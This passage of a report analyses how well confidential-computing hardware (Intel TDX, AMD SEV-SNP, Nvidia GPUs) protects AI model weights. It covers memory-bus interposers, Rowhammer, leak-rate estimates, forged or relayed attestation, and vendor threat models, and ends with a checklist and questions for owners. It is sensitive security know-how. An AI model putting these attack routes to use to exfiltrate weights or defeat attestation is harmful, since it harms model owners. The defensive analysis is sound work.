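The unprotected completion signals could also matter to a model owner. After telling the GPU to erase memory, the driver waits for a signal that the job is done, and a host could tamper with that signal. The researchers didn't show that such tampering leaves weights in memory.

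The weights travel by the CUDA route, which the researchers couldn't inspect. They saw CUDA request encryption keys and call encryption functions, and inferred that it encrypts the weights before putting them in the staging buffer. However, they called their account of the details "reasoned speculation". Independent evidence is therefore weak for the part of Nvidia's system that carries the weights, though it is good for several supporting parts.

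Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which of the GPU's internal processors handles attestation, because Nvidia's patents name one and a talk by its engineers names another. The researchers don't think this affects security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it shows how little outsiders can confirm about the hardware. The researchers also couldn't test NVLink, because their machine didn't support multi-GPU confidential mode.

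The team reported all its findings to Nvidia's security staff, and the 2026 paper mentions no reply. Newer drivers have separate keys for erasing memory. One of them was still unused when the researchers looked, and they suspect Nvidia may plan to encrypt the erasure commands with it.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

In spring 2026, three teams published attacks that use Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of Nvidia GPUs. In the first, *GDDRHammer*, the bit flips let an attacker read and write all of the CPU's memory, according to a co-author quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). The second, *GeForge*, does much the same by corrupting the GPU's page tables.

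Those two attacks work only if the server's IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings. The IOMMU restricts which memory a device can reach. The third attack works even with the IOMMU on and gives the attacker full administrator rights.

The first two attacks target GDDR, the memory in graphics and workstation cards, whereas the H100 uses HBM. The third was demonstrated on the RTX A6000, a workstation card that is older than Hopper and has no confidential mode. None of this establishes that Rowhammer would work against a GPU in confidential mode.

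In confidential mode, an attacker who hijacked the GPU probably couldn't use it to reach the VM's private data in the main processor's memory. TDX and SEV-SNP let the GPU access only the pages that the VM has marked as shared, which include the staging buffer. The attacker would also need to run a program on the GPU. In this mode, the GPU belongs to one VM at a time, and Nvidia doesn't support its usual feature for dividing a GPU among several users.

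A model owner has more reason to worry if customers can run their own programs on the GPU that holds the weights. Nvidia protects GPU memory with access controls rather than encryption, so a bit flip that altered those controls might expose the weights directly.

Gu and colleagues list other attacks on GPUs from 2022 to 2024, including leaks through caches and electromagnetic signals. These usually require access to the victim's GPU, so they would be most useful to someone who had already broken into the confidential VM. Researchers also reconstructed AI models in 2020 and 2021 by watching traffic on memory and PCIe buses. Encryption on both buses now makes that harder.

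### How long would it take to leak a trillion weights?

Many attacks on TEEs leak data slowly, and large models contain a lot of data. A trillion one-byte weights contain 8 trillion bits, which would take about 254 years to leak at 1,000 bits a second. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second at the same rate.

The host already has the encrypted weights on its disks. If it gets the key, it can decrypt all of them outside the TEE. A slow leak is therefore dangerous mainly when it can expose a key.

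Faster leaks change the comparison:

| Leak rate | A trillion one-byte weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits per second | 254 years | 0.26 seconds |
| 497,000 bits per second | 186 days | 0.0005 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | Almost instant |

*SNPeek* achieved the middle rate with a program written to signal data to the host. At that speed, someone with a malicious program beside the weights could plausibly steal the whole model. The last row is an illustrative speed for a host that has switched a VM into debug mode, as several attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX allow, and is copying its memory without needing a key.

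The 254-year estimate is also for a single server and a very large model. A model with 8 billion one-byte weights would take about two years at 1,000 bits a second. If an operator ran the trillion-weight model on 1,000 servers and leaked a different part from each, it would have the whole model in about three months. An attacker who has to guess some of the bits, or can observe the weights only at certain moments, would need longer.

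Besides the key that decrypts the stored weights, an attacker might steal an attestation key or the secret that the VM shares with the GPU. With an attestation key, the attacker can ask the key server for the weights' key, as TEE.fail showed. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's software derives all 44 of its encryption and signing keys for an H100 from the shared secret. A host could record the encrypted traffic in the staging buffer while the weights load, and if it later got the secret from the VM's memory, it could decrypt the recording. The VM and the GPU agree on a new secret after each reset, but that wouldn't protect a recording made under the old one.

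## Is it reasonable to exclude physical access?

Excluding physical access is reasonable for many customers. A company that already trusts its cloud provider's buildings and staff gets useful protection from a TEE against hackers who take over the provider's software. The exclusion is harder to defend when a vendor advertises protection from the provider itself, and it leaves a serious gap for anyone whose model weights a government might want to steal.

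### The case for the exclusion

Intel and AMD had both published limits on physical protection by 2021, although AMD's table doesn't fit some of the later attacks well and Intel's paper covered only SGX. They also had an engineering reason for those limits, since guaranteeing freshness for terabytes of memory would reduce speed and capacity for every customer, including the many who will never face an attacker with an interposer.

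Software attacks are also easier to repeat. Mior, which XCA calls a software-only attack, requires control of the hypervisor and BIOS. A hacker who gained that control across a cloud company's network could attack one suitable server after another without entering a building. An interposer requires a visit to each server. At ten minutes per visit, fitting 1,000 servers would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Door logs and cameras might record the technician, and someone could find the device left in each server.

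Asad and colleagues defend the exclusion in their June 2026 primer on SEV-SNP. A customer can consistently trust the cloud company to keep the hardware but not to run the hypervisor, because different people often do the two jobs. A hacker abroad who breaks into the hypervisor can't attach a circuit board to the server, and an administrator may control thousands of machines without a key to the room they are in. A TEE can protect a customer from both. Asad and colleagues add that defending against physical attacks costs substantially more, and that the company housing the hardware generally provides that defence.

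They conclude that TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out. AMD did exclude attackers who tamper with a running machine's memory bus, and such attackers broke SEV-SNP. But by this reasoning, no excluded attack could ever count against the exclusion, whether it cost $10 or $170,000. The argument shows that AMD was consistent, but leaves open whether the exclusion is reasonable.

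DDRop also makes it harder to tell which kinds of physical access SEV-SNP excludes. Asad and colleagues write that interposer attacks require possession of the running machine. They say SEV-SNP's threat model covers technicians who can touch machines only when they are not running. But someone installing an interposer under a memory module would normally switch the server off first. After the restart, the DDRop attacker works through the hypervisor and BIOS, which are also untrusted under that model. A technician and an administrator, both covered by the threat model, could therefore together carry out an attack that it excludes.

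BadRAM doesn't always require physical access. The attack changes the size that a memory module reports, and AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists three ways an attacker could do this: with physical access, by running privileged software on a machine whose module doesn't lock that information, or by controlling the BIOS update process. The last two don't require anyone to touch the server, so a customer can't assume an attack is purely physical just because researchers first demonstrated it by hand.

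### Who can reach the server

Critics argue that excluding physical access undermines the purpose of a TEE. Asad and colleagues themselves write that a TEE's value comes from "what no longer needs to be trusted", and that it replaces a boundary of contracts and company policies with one that the silicon enforces. Against physical attacks, the customer still has to rely on the contracts and policies of the company that the TEE was supposed to guard against.

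De Meulemeester and colleagues give three ways in which an attacker might get the single brief visit that DDRop needs:

- Technicians, administrators or contractors with access to the server racks could install the interposer.
- Someone could plant it, or swap in a modified memory module, while the equipment is in transit or being set up.
- Law enforcement or another part of a government could compel the company to give it access.

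The Battering RAM researchers had given a similar list a year earlier and, according to SecurityWeek, included tampering with memory modules during manufacture.

Guards and logs work better against some of these threats than others. They may deter an insider, who has a badge but could be identified afterwards. They do little about a module that someone modified before delivery, because the provider's staff will bring it into the building and install it. If a government compels access, the provider has to let it in, and a court may forbid the provider to tell the customer. Guards at the provider's data centre are no help against a thief who extracts an attestation key from a processor bought elsewhere.

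Falling attack costs matter because the industry defines its goal partly in economic terms. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose members include Intel, AMD and Nvidia, says in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that the aim is to make it economically or logically unviable for a machine's owner or operator to get at the data inside a running TEE. A device with $159 of parts could easily be worth building for someone who wants a valuable model. Frontier models have also become more valuable targets. VentureBeat cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training them has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

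The consortium also puts "basic physical attacks" in scope, and its examples include monitoring a bus, which WireTap and TEE.fail both do. The consortium is describing the field in general, so Intel and AMD are free to promise less for their products. Still, a buyer who looked up what confidential computing means would have found bus monitoring among the threats it addresses. Nvidia also uses the phrase "basic physical attacks" in its threat model, which makes it more likely that Nvidia meant to include devices on the memory bus.

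### Attestation doesn't reveal where the server is

A customer who accepts that a TEE is safe only in a guarded building needs to know whether the server is in one. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation doesn't provide this information. An attestation report can prove that a VM is running on a genuine Intel processor, but not whether that processor is in a large cloud company's data centre or in somebody's garage.

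Most of the authors work at Flashbots, which uses TEEs in the software it develops for the Ethereum blockchain. Some blockchain networks let anyone host a TEE, so the argument about guards and logs doesn't apply to them. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers demonstrated their attack against a non-production copy of a Flashbots network. An AI developer who installs a model on a customer's premises is in a similar position, since the customer may be the person most interested in opening the server.

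Rezabek and colleagues' main proposal resembles the 2022 proposal for listing AMD processors. A cloud company would publish the unique identifiers of its Intel processors, and customers would check the attestation evidence against the list themselves. Only Intel can decrypt the identifier, so no one could alter it without Intel's involvement.

The list would take some work to maintain. When a cloud company moves a running VM to another machine, the identifier changes and the customer has to check again. Intel and AMD also handle identifiers differently, so the scheme would need an industry standard. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that customers would still depend on the cloud company for physical protection, but customers could use the list to see which company that is.

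They also suggest that an independent body could certify the site and confirm that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Sensors could then detect later intrusions, as they say Apple's do. This would help against insiders and tampered deliveries, provided the certifier inspects the memory modules as well as the locks. A government that can compel the host might also be able to compel the certifier.

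The more demanding alternative is to include physical attacks and tampering in the chip supply chain in the threat model. Rezabek and colleagues think this is less likely to happen because it requires new TEE designs. They still call for it because identifying the host doesn't stop the host from attacking.

### What the companies tell customers

A narrow threat model is easier to accept if the advertising promises no more than the model covers. The claims below come from Nvidia's confidential computing page, a security report by Intel (2026), AMD's original description of SEV, and the customer documentation of enclaive, which sells confidential cloud services. Each appears beside the same company's technical position.

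| Company | Claim to customers | Technical position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Confidential VMs protect data "even from the host infrastructure provider" (December 2026) | Excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and leaves the VM's memory to the processor vendor (August 2025) |
| Intel | "End-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads (2026) | Partial confidentiality and no freshness against physical attacks (November 2025, unchanged in April 2026) |
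| AMD | A malicious administrator "would not be able to access the data" in a VM (2016) | Physical attacks are out of scope (October 2025) |
| enclaive | Intel TDX protects against "DRAM probing" (undated) | For Arm's equivalent of TDX, excludes "live probing" of memory (undated) |

Nvidia's claim is true of the provider's software, within the limits of the processor's TEE. But the provider also has technicians, and Nvidia doesn't restrict the claim to software. On the same page, it presents attestation as a way to ensure protection "regardless of where the platform or workload is running". After Battering RAM, Intel gave customers nearly the opposite advice. It said they "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", and those properties depend on where the machine is.

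Intel's "end-to-end" claim refers to TDX combined with TDX Connect, its feature for attaching devices such as GPUs to a confidential VM. Together they can protect the link to the GPU, but data also passes through the VM's memory modules. A customer would have to read Intel's separate paper on memory protection to learn that someone could restore old data in those modules.

AMD's claim and bulletin are weaker evidence, because the claim is nine years older than the bulletin and concerns an earlier version of SEV. AMD had also published narrower descriptions in between. Enclaive may simply have trusted Intel, whose engineers had listed protection against memory probing among TDX's objectives. Cloud companies write much of what customers read, and they can turn a chipmaker's vague sentence into a firmer promise.

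Under the threat models that Intel and AMD have published, customers rely mostly on contractual trust in the cloud provider for protection against physical attacks. Press coverage can also obscure this. VentureBeat wrote that Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack would let security managers verify their cloud arrangements cryptographically instead of relying on contractual trust.

### Physical protection in other products

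AMD does sell protection against physical attacks to customers who buy its adaptive chips, which include FPGAs. Customers can configure the circuits in these chips for their own purposes, and the configuration can be valuable. AMD says on its design security page that customers invest heavily in their products and that its devices must protect those investments from cloning and reverse engineering. An AI developer could make the same argument for protecting model weights.

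AMD's answers about these chips depended on the product. In February 2026, researchers showed they could recover the configuration of an older FPGA, the 7 Series, by optically probing the back of the silicon. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) placed the attack outside the chip's threat model. On 2 September, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) gave the same answer to another optical attack and advised customers with high physical risk to consider tamper-evident enclosures.

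Ten weeks later, AMD announced new chips that defend against attacks through the back of the chip. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, reports that AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, over the whole back of the main one. If someone removes or tampers with it, the chip won't start. The chips also have two kinds of voltage-glitch detector, which can catch glitches on two power supplies at once. AMD intends them for defence, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data-centre networking, and plans to start production in the first half of 2028.

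AMD almost certainly began designing these chips long before it published the 2026 bulletins, so it was calling an attack out of scope for an old product while developing a defence to sell in a new one. In its press release, reprinted by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD advertises protection against "sophisticated physical attacks", the same phrase Nvidia uses for what it excludes.

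Silicon over the back of a chip wouldn't stop an interposer on the memory bus. Another AMD product, an adaptive chip called the Versal Premium Gen 2, comes closer to doing so. ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that it can encrypt its memory with rolling counters that block replay attacks, a kind of protection that server TEEs lack. Adaptive chips usually have far less memory than a server, so the counters take up less space. AMD therefore knows how to build replay protection, and the main obstacles on servers are the cost of protecting that much memory and whether enough customers would pay it.

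Customers can influence such decisions. AMD quietly removed memory encryption from some consumer Ryzen processors through a firmware update. It then promised to restore the feature after "valuable community feedback", according to *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026). Restoring a feature the chip already has is much easier than redesigning server memory, so this is only a small sign of what customer pressure could achieve.

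Vera Rubin is the most relevant announcement for AI servers, since VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. But encryption alone doesn't bring interposers into scope, because the memory traffic in TEE.fail and DDRop was encrypted too. A buyer would still need Nvidia to state whether the CPUs encrypt the same data differently each time it is written to memory and whether they detect stale data. The buyer would also need AMD to name the physical attacks that its EPYC 9006 generation mitigates.

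### Which arguments survive against a state?

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), published a position paper on confidential computing on 1 October 2025, four weeks before TEE.fail. ANSSI said the technology provides significant defence in depth but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. A state could gain such an administrator by recruiting someone inside a cloud company.

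The argument that physical attacks don't scale fails for model weights. It holds for a cloud company with a million customers, where tampering with one server exposes only the few customers whose data is on it. But every server with a complete copy of a model has the same weights, and a thief needs only one copy. If the owner encrypts all the copies with the same key, a thief who extracts the key from one server can decrypt the rest.

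The critics' argument about falling costs is also weaker for an owner worried about states. A state could have afforded the $170,000 setup in 2020, so excluding physical access was already a serious problem for that owner. Cheap interposers mainly make theft possible for criminals and lone insiders as well.

The vendors published these exclusions early, which is a good answer to the charge that they changed their story, at least where the documents were clear. The overhead of guaranteeing freshness is a good explanation of why the chips lack it, but neither point reduces the risk to the weights.

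The vendors' point about software still holds. States also break into networks remotely, which is usually less risky than sending someone into a data centre, and a TEE makes the weights harder to reach after such a break-in. Attacks like Mior show that this protection can fail, but AMD treats those failures as its responsibility to fix.

Whether guards and logs are enough depends on who controls the building. If the owner of the weights runs the servers at its own guarded site and inspects the hardware on arrival, it can reasonably rely on guards and logs for much of the protection that the chip doesn't provide. It can't reasonably do so if the servers are in a customer's building, or in a country whose government wants the weights, because the guards there may work for whoever is trying to steal them.

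## How should someone protecting model weights read these statements?

A model owner reads a security bulletin to decide whether to send the key for the weights to a particular server. That decision also depends on who can get to the server. The owner can go from the bulletin to a decision in eight steps. In the example used here, the owner is reading Intel's TEE.fail notice of 28 October 2025, and the weights pass through a TDX virtual machine on a fifth-generation Xeon.

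1. Find the document the vendor cites, and its date. In the notice, Intel refers to its statement of the previous day, which cites the 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues. That paper covers only SGX, so the owner also needs Intel's later memory-protection paper, which covers TDX. Save a copy, because editions can be hard to tell apart. Intel labelled the April 2026 edition revision 1.1 on the cover, 1.2 in the revision history and 1.0 in the page footers.

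2. Find the exact row or sentence. For loss of confidentiality through physical attacks, Intel's entry is "Partial", and a footnote limits the protection to attackers who see the ciphertext only once. If no row fits the attack, as with AMD's table and TEE.fail, treat the attack as excluded.

3. Restate the attack as a capability, without its name. Someone who can attach a device to a server's memory and also control its host software can steal the server's attestation key. Someone who holds such a key can forge reports from anywhere.

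4. Ask who has each capability in your deployment. Stealing a key from your own server takes one person, or two working together, with access to both the room and the hypervisor. Anyone who has bought a suitable server and attacked it at home can forge reports.

5. Check which chips and settings apply. Intel lists the fifth-generation Xeon as affected. The chip supports cryptographic integrity, but that mode doesn't stop a device that only records traffic. For the GPU, Nvidia tells operators to check their hardware, driver and firmware versions against a compatibility matrix.

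6. Check whether attestation reveals the setting. Intel's certificates show the integrity mode. Nothing in the evidence shows whether someone has fitted an interposer, and the evidence alone doesn't show who owns the machine.

7. Combine the CPU and GPU statements, and plan by the weaker one. Nvidia lists protection from memory-bus interposers as a goal, but Intel doesn't promise it for the VM's memory, which the weights and their key pass through. The owner should plan as if Nvidia had never mentioned it.

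8. Write down what now depends on people, buildings or software, with a name beside each entry. Here the list would include keeping hypervisor administrators out of the server room, inspecting the memory modules, and making the key server reject machines it doesn't recognise.

The attacks in AMD's side-channel bulletins require control of the hypervisor, which every host administrator has, so guards don't help. Someone has to confirm that the code that decrypts the weights runs in constant time and, on chips without ciphertext hiding, that it doesn't write repeating values.

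### How strong an attacker to plan for

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out RAND's five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, summarises three of them. SL1 systems can stop amateurs, SL3 systems can stop criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that is a state's priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or working towards SL3, and that a few had begun on SL4.

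*SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers at the top level as having expertise years ahead of what is public. An owner planning for SL5 should therefore assume that such attackers can carry out at least the published attacks.

At SL4 and SL5, RAND calls for the TEE to include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD processors provide only part of that protection, so the building's physical security has to provide the rest.

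RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities. They would divide the system into isolated parts, use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and restrict who can get near the machines. RAND considers this possible with proven technology. But the facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

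AI developers' designs for confidential inference also depend on more than the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to the period when the model is running, and warn that insecure backups of the weights could defeat it. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes Apple's approach, in which Apple controls how the servers are made, set up and run. This lets Apple check the hardware at every stage, but outsiders can't independently verify those checks.

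Meta uses SEV-SNP for some WhatsApp features. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Meta said it had added protections that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers. Meta didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD chip.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) presents a design for running protected workloads, including models, on rented clusters. The design relies on the "datacenter" or "colo" (a building where several firms keep their servers) for physical protection. The paper doesn't assess how well guarded that building is, so the owner of the weights has to ask.

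### One model in three places

Suppose a developer wants to run the same model in its own data centre, at a large cloud company and at a small firm that rents out GPUs. In each place, the developer stores the weights encrypted, and its own key server releases the key to an attested TDX virtual machine with Nvidia GPUs.

Three kinds of attacker might try to steal the weights. A malicious administrator controls the hypervisor and BIOS but can't enter the server room. A technician can open the server for ten minutes but has no password for the host. A state-backed team can recruit staff, tamper with deliveries, attack processors it has bought, and order local companies to cooperate.

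The vendors' statements are the same everywhere, but the remaining risks differ:

| Attacker | Vendors' position | Left in the developer's data centre | Left at the large cloud | Left at the rental firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious administrator | Intel covers the attack, except side channels | Side channels, and access to the key server or backups | Side channels and late firmware updates | Side channels, and the administrator may also be the technician |
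| Technician with brief access | Intel promises partial confidentiality and no replay protection; Nvidia covers the link to the GPU | An accomplice who controls the host | An accomplice in another department | The technician may already control the host |
| State-backed team | Intel covers attacks through host software but not the memory bus | Recruited staff and tampered hardware | The same, plus legal orders to the company | The same, plus a firm the state has bought or set up |

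In the developer's own data centre, the administrator may be able to take the weights without attacking the TEE. Someone who can change the key server's list of approved software could add a program that copies the weights out, and TDX would protect that program like any other. The developer should require two people to approve each change to the list, neither of them a hypervisor administrator.

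The technician would gain little alone, because TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's software. A rule that nobody may have both physical access to the hardware and control of that software is therefore one of the most useful defences, and a developer can impose it on its own staff. But a state can get around the rule by recruiting one person with each kind of access.

Intel promises the same protection against the large cloud's administrator. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 confirms that the TDX threat model includes a malicious hypervisor, host operating system and BIOS. The reviewers didn't assess leaks through memory access patterns, so the developer still has to check its own code for those. The developer can't install firmware on the cloud's servers, but its key server can refuse machines whose reports show old firmware.

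A large cloud company may separate its technicians from its administrators better than a small developer could. A technician there might need help from someone who runs the software to find which of thousands of servers holds the weights. A government order removes that protection, because the company would have to make both employees cooperate. The developer's main defence against such an order is its choice of cloud company and country.

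At the rental firm, the person who runs the hypervisor may also have installed the servers. That person has everything TEE.fail and DDRop require except the equipment, which is cheap. Intel's promise about malicious administrators still holds for what they do through software, but it offers little protection against an administrator who can open the case. The developer should assume that the firm's owner could take the weights. Confidential computing would still help against an outsider who hacked the firm's systems, so the developer could reasonably send a model there if it could tolerate the weights being stolen.

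### Checking whose machine it is

After the 2025 interposer attacks, Intel suggested that platform owners identify the certificates their machines hold. Intel has since developed a standard way to do this, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes the format.

Suppose a cloud company owns a server whose Intel certificate contains the identifier 7F3A. The company signs a statement that 7F3A belongs to it. When a VM on that server requests the key that decrypts the weights, the key server finds 7F3A in the attestation evidence, looks up the matching statement and checks the company's signature. It sends the key only if the developer has approved that company.

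Checking the chip against the cloud company's list stops most forgers who attack a processor at home. They can put any measurement in a false report, but the vendor's certificate ties a stolen signing key to the chip it came from, and that chip isn't on the list. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains this link for a similar scheme. A key stolen from a listed chip would still work until the company or Intel withdrew it.

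Endorsements can also go out of date before they expire. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to cancel one early. If a company signs an endorsement in January 2027 and sells the server a year later, the endorsement could remain valid for another four years. If endorsements lasted only a month, that gap would be at most a month. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods and a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier that old endorsements don't match.

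Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a worse case, in which a dishonest operator carries an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine can keep passing the check from its new location until the endorsement expires or someone updates the inventory. An endorsement shows who claims to own a machine, and the developer has to infer from that where it is and who can touch it. The small rental firm, for example, could sign genuine endorsements for servers it keeps in an unlocked room.

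The developer may have other options, depending on the processor and the host:

- Google publishes a registry of its TDX machines. In Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the company explains how to look up a processor's identifier and find the zone it is in and the date when Google last set up its attestation certificates. Google also puts a fingerprint of the customer's project, zone and VM number in the attestation report, so that a report from one VM can't stand in for another's. Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its own verification software, but notes that it works only for Google and would prefer Intel's scheme, which any host can adopt.

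- AMD can issue a registered cloud company with a signing key that SEV-SNP machines use in place of the chip's own. The report then identifies the company. According to Sakurai, AMD intends this for cloud providers, so a developer with its own data centre probably couldn't use it.

- Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation sign a list of its own machines, whether they use Intel, AMD or Arm processors. The organisation can also revoke an entry without waiting for the chip vendor. The prototype added about 5 milliseconds to a TDX check. Sakurai had to emulate the Arm hardware, which wasn't yet on sale.

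*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that also checks some of the host's software. It links the VM's attestation to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a machine started. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that the TPM's measurements match those in the VM's attestation. On a dedicated machine, the design can also confirm that the approved hypervisor is running, which should make some of the side-channel attacks harder.

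Sakurai objects that a TPM adds another component to attack and takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond. The delay hardly matters for weights, since the key server normally needs to check a machine only when a VM starts. A more serious limit is that the design relies on running measurements, which SEV-SNP lacks, so the researchers built it for TDX. They also assume that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from a physical attack. That is plausible for theft by the company, but less so when a government secretly orders the company to help.

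The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to avoid relying on one company's word. Its members keep a public registry that records which building each processor is in, and several of them check and sign each entry, according to zkVerify (2025), which belongs to the alliance. The checking methods Sakurai lists include site visits by witnesses and tamper-evident radio tags. Outside witnesses would be especially useful at a small rental firm, whose own claims are less credible than a large cloud provider's. But witnesses can confirm only what they saw on the day, so a later change would go unnoticed unless the tags or another visit revealed it.

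### When an attested connection reaches the wrong machine

A key server has to verify that the VM described in the report is the one at the other end of its network connection. Attested TLS does this by combining attestation with the encryption used for secure websites. The VM commonly puts a fingerprint of its TLS certificate in the part of the report whose contents it can set.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) used formal analysis, which checks a protocol's rules mathematically, and found that attackers could divert such connections. The problem affected both Intel's version, RA-TLS, and a draft internet standard.

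Suppose the developer runs approved software on server A in a guarded data centre, and an attacker runs an identical copy on server B in a garage. Server B has a genuine processor, so it can produce a valid report with the approved measurement. If the attacker redirects the key server's connection from A to B, the software checks still pass, and the key server sends the key to a machine whose memory the attacker can tap.

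In a relay attack, the attacker instead sits between the key server and the honest VM, opens a connection to each, and uses the VM's genuine report to pass as the VM. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relaying. It lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems. The protections Meta described in 2025 were meant to stop forged servers, but a diverted connection can reach a machine whose report is genuine.

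OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records a relay flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft for the internet standards body, lists 14 published vulnerability entries for attestation during the opening exchange of a TLS connection, three of them critical. Some entries appear to be the same flaw numbered by different databases, so there are probably fewer than 14 separate flaws.

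Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the fault lies in how these protocols connect attestation to the network, and that the hardware's root of trust is intact. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a system that attests a machine before supplying its secrets, but the technical distinction is sound.

For model weights, the order of those steps solves only part of the problem. If the key server encrypts the weights' key with a public key from the report, an attacker who relays an honest VM's report can't decrypt the message, because only that VM can. But in a diversion, the VM on server B made the report and can decrypt the message, and the attacker then reads the key from B's memory with an interposer.

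Sakurai argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. If both servers belong to the same well-guarded company and run the same approved software, sending the key to the wrong one does little harm. Checking the machine's owner would therefore stop the garage attack, though not an attack by an insider at the approved company.

Researchers are also working on the protocols. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changes to existing programs. Its evaluation used confidential VMs on processors from the Chinese company Hygon, so an owner using Intel or AMD processors would want further tests. A better protocol can prove which VM is at the other end of the connection, but the owner still needs to know whether somebody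 has physically opened the server it runs on.

### What else the key server should require

On TDX machines, the key server can require cryptographic integrity. TEE.fail and DDRop can still produce false reports in that mode, so the owner of the weights should require both cryptographic integrity and a check on who owns the machine.

The key server can require ciphertext hiding on AMD's Zen 5 processors, since the attestation report shows whether it is enabled. Ciphertext hiding helps against a malicious administrator but not against a technician with a device on the memory bus.

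Short-lived keys protect weights less well than they protect most secrets, because someone who has decrypted the weights can keep them for good, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen password. If each server has its own key, a key stolen at the rental firm won't open files copied from the cloud, but it will still open the rental firm's copy, which is the whole model. Changing the key with each new version of the model at least keeps an old key from opening the new version.

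Putting a time limit on permission to receive the key is more useful. The owner can require a new attestation whenever a VM restarts, and remove a server from the approved list as soon as the host retires it. Someone who later steals the server would not be able to use it to get the key. This doesn't help if the thief copied the key while the server was still approved.

Tamper-evident seals, cameras and case-open switches help the owner notice that someone has physically accessed a server, but usually only afterwards, when the weights may already be gone. They are more effective if the owner ties key release to them, so that an opened server gets no key until a second person has inspected it. This also protects against a device that a technician installs while the server is off, since the attacker needs the server to restart and receive the key.

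Inspectors need to look under the memory modules, because a speed test won't reveal a DDRop interposer. New servers need the same inspection before they first receive a key.

An attacker might also steal an attestation key during delivery without leaving a device behind. Sakurai suggests a factory reset when the server arrives. Intel's endorsements use an identifier that changes with the reset, so a report signed with the stolen key would no longer match. TEE Anchor uses an identifier tied to the processor, and Sakurai leaves a resettable identifier to future work. Intel's scheme is therefore probably safer against tampering during delivery.

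### Questions for the vendor and the host

The Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* is a good example of asking something specific. In it, a customer named Elod asked what an owner should do after someone extracts a machine's certification key, whether recovery requires an update across the whole platform, and how long it takes before verifiers reject the stolen key.

An owner could also ask the chip vendor:

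- Which document, edition and row describe the physical attacks you exclude for this exact processor and TEE?
- Can someone learn anything by recording the memory bus for as long as the VM runs?
- Which protections are optional, and which field of the attestation evidence shows that each one is on?
- When you fix an attack that you consider out of scope, will you publish a value that our key server can check?
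- For Nvidia, does "basic physical attacks" include a device on the processor's memory bus, and who is responsible for stopping it?

The company that houses the servers should be able to answer these:

- Does anyone have both physical access to our servers and control of their host software, and who outside your company has confirmed the answer?
- Will you sign a list of the machines we use, and how soon do you remove one that you move, repair or sell?
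- Who inspects the memory modules after delivery and after each repair, and can we see the records?
- How long do you take to install new processor firmware?
- Who owns the building, and which contractors can enter it?
- Which governments could order you to give them access, and would you be allowed to tell us?
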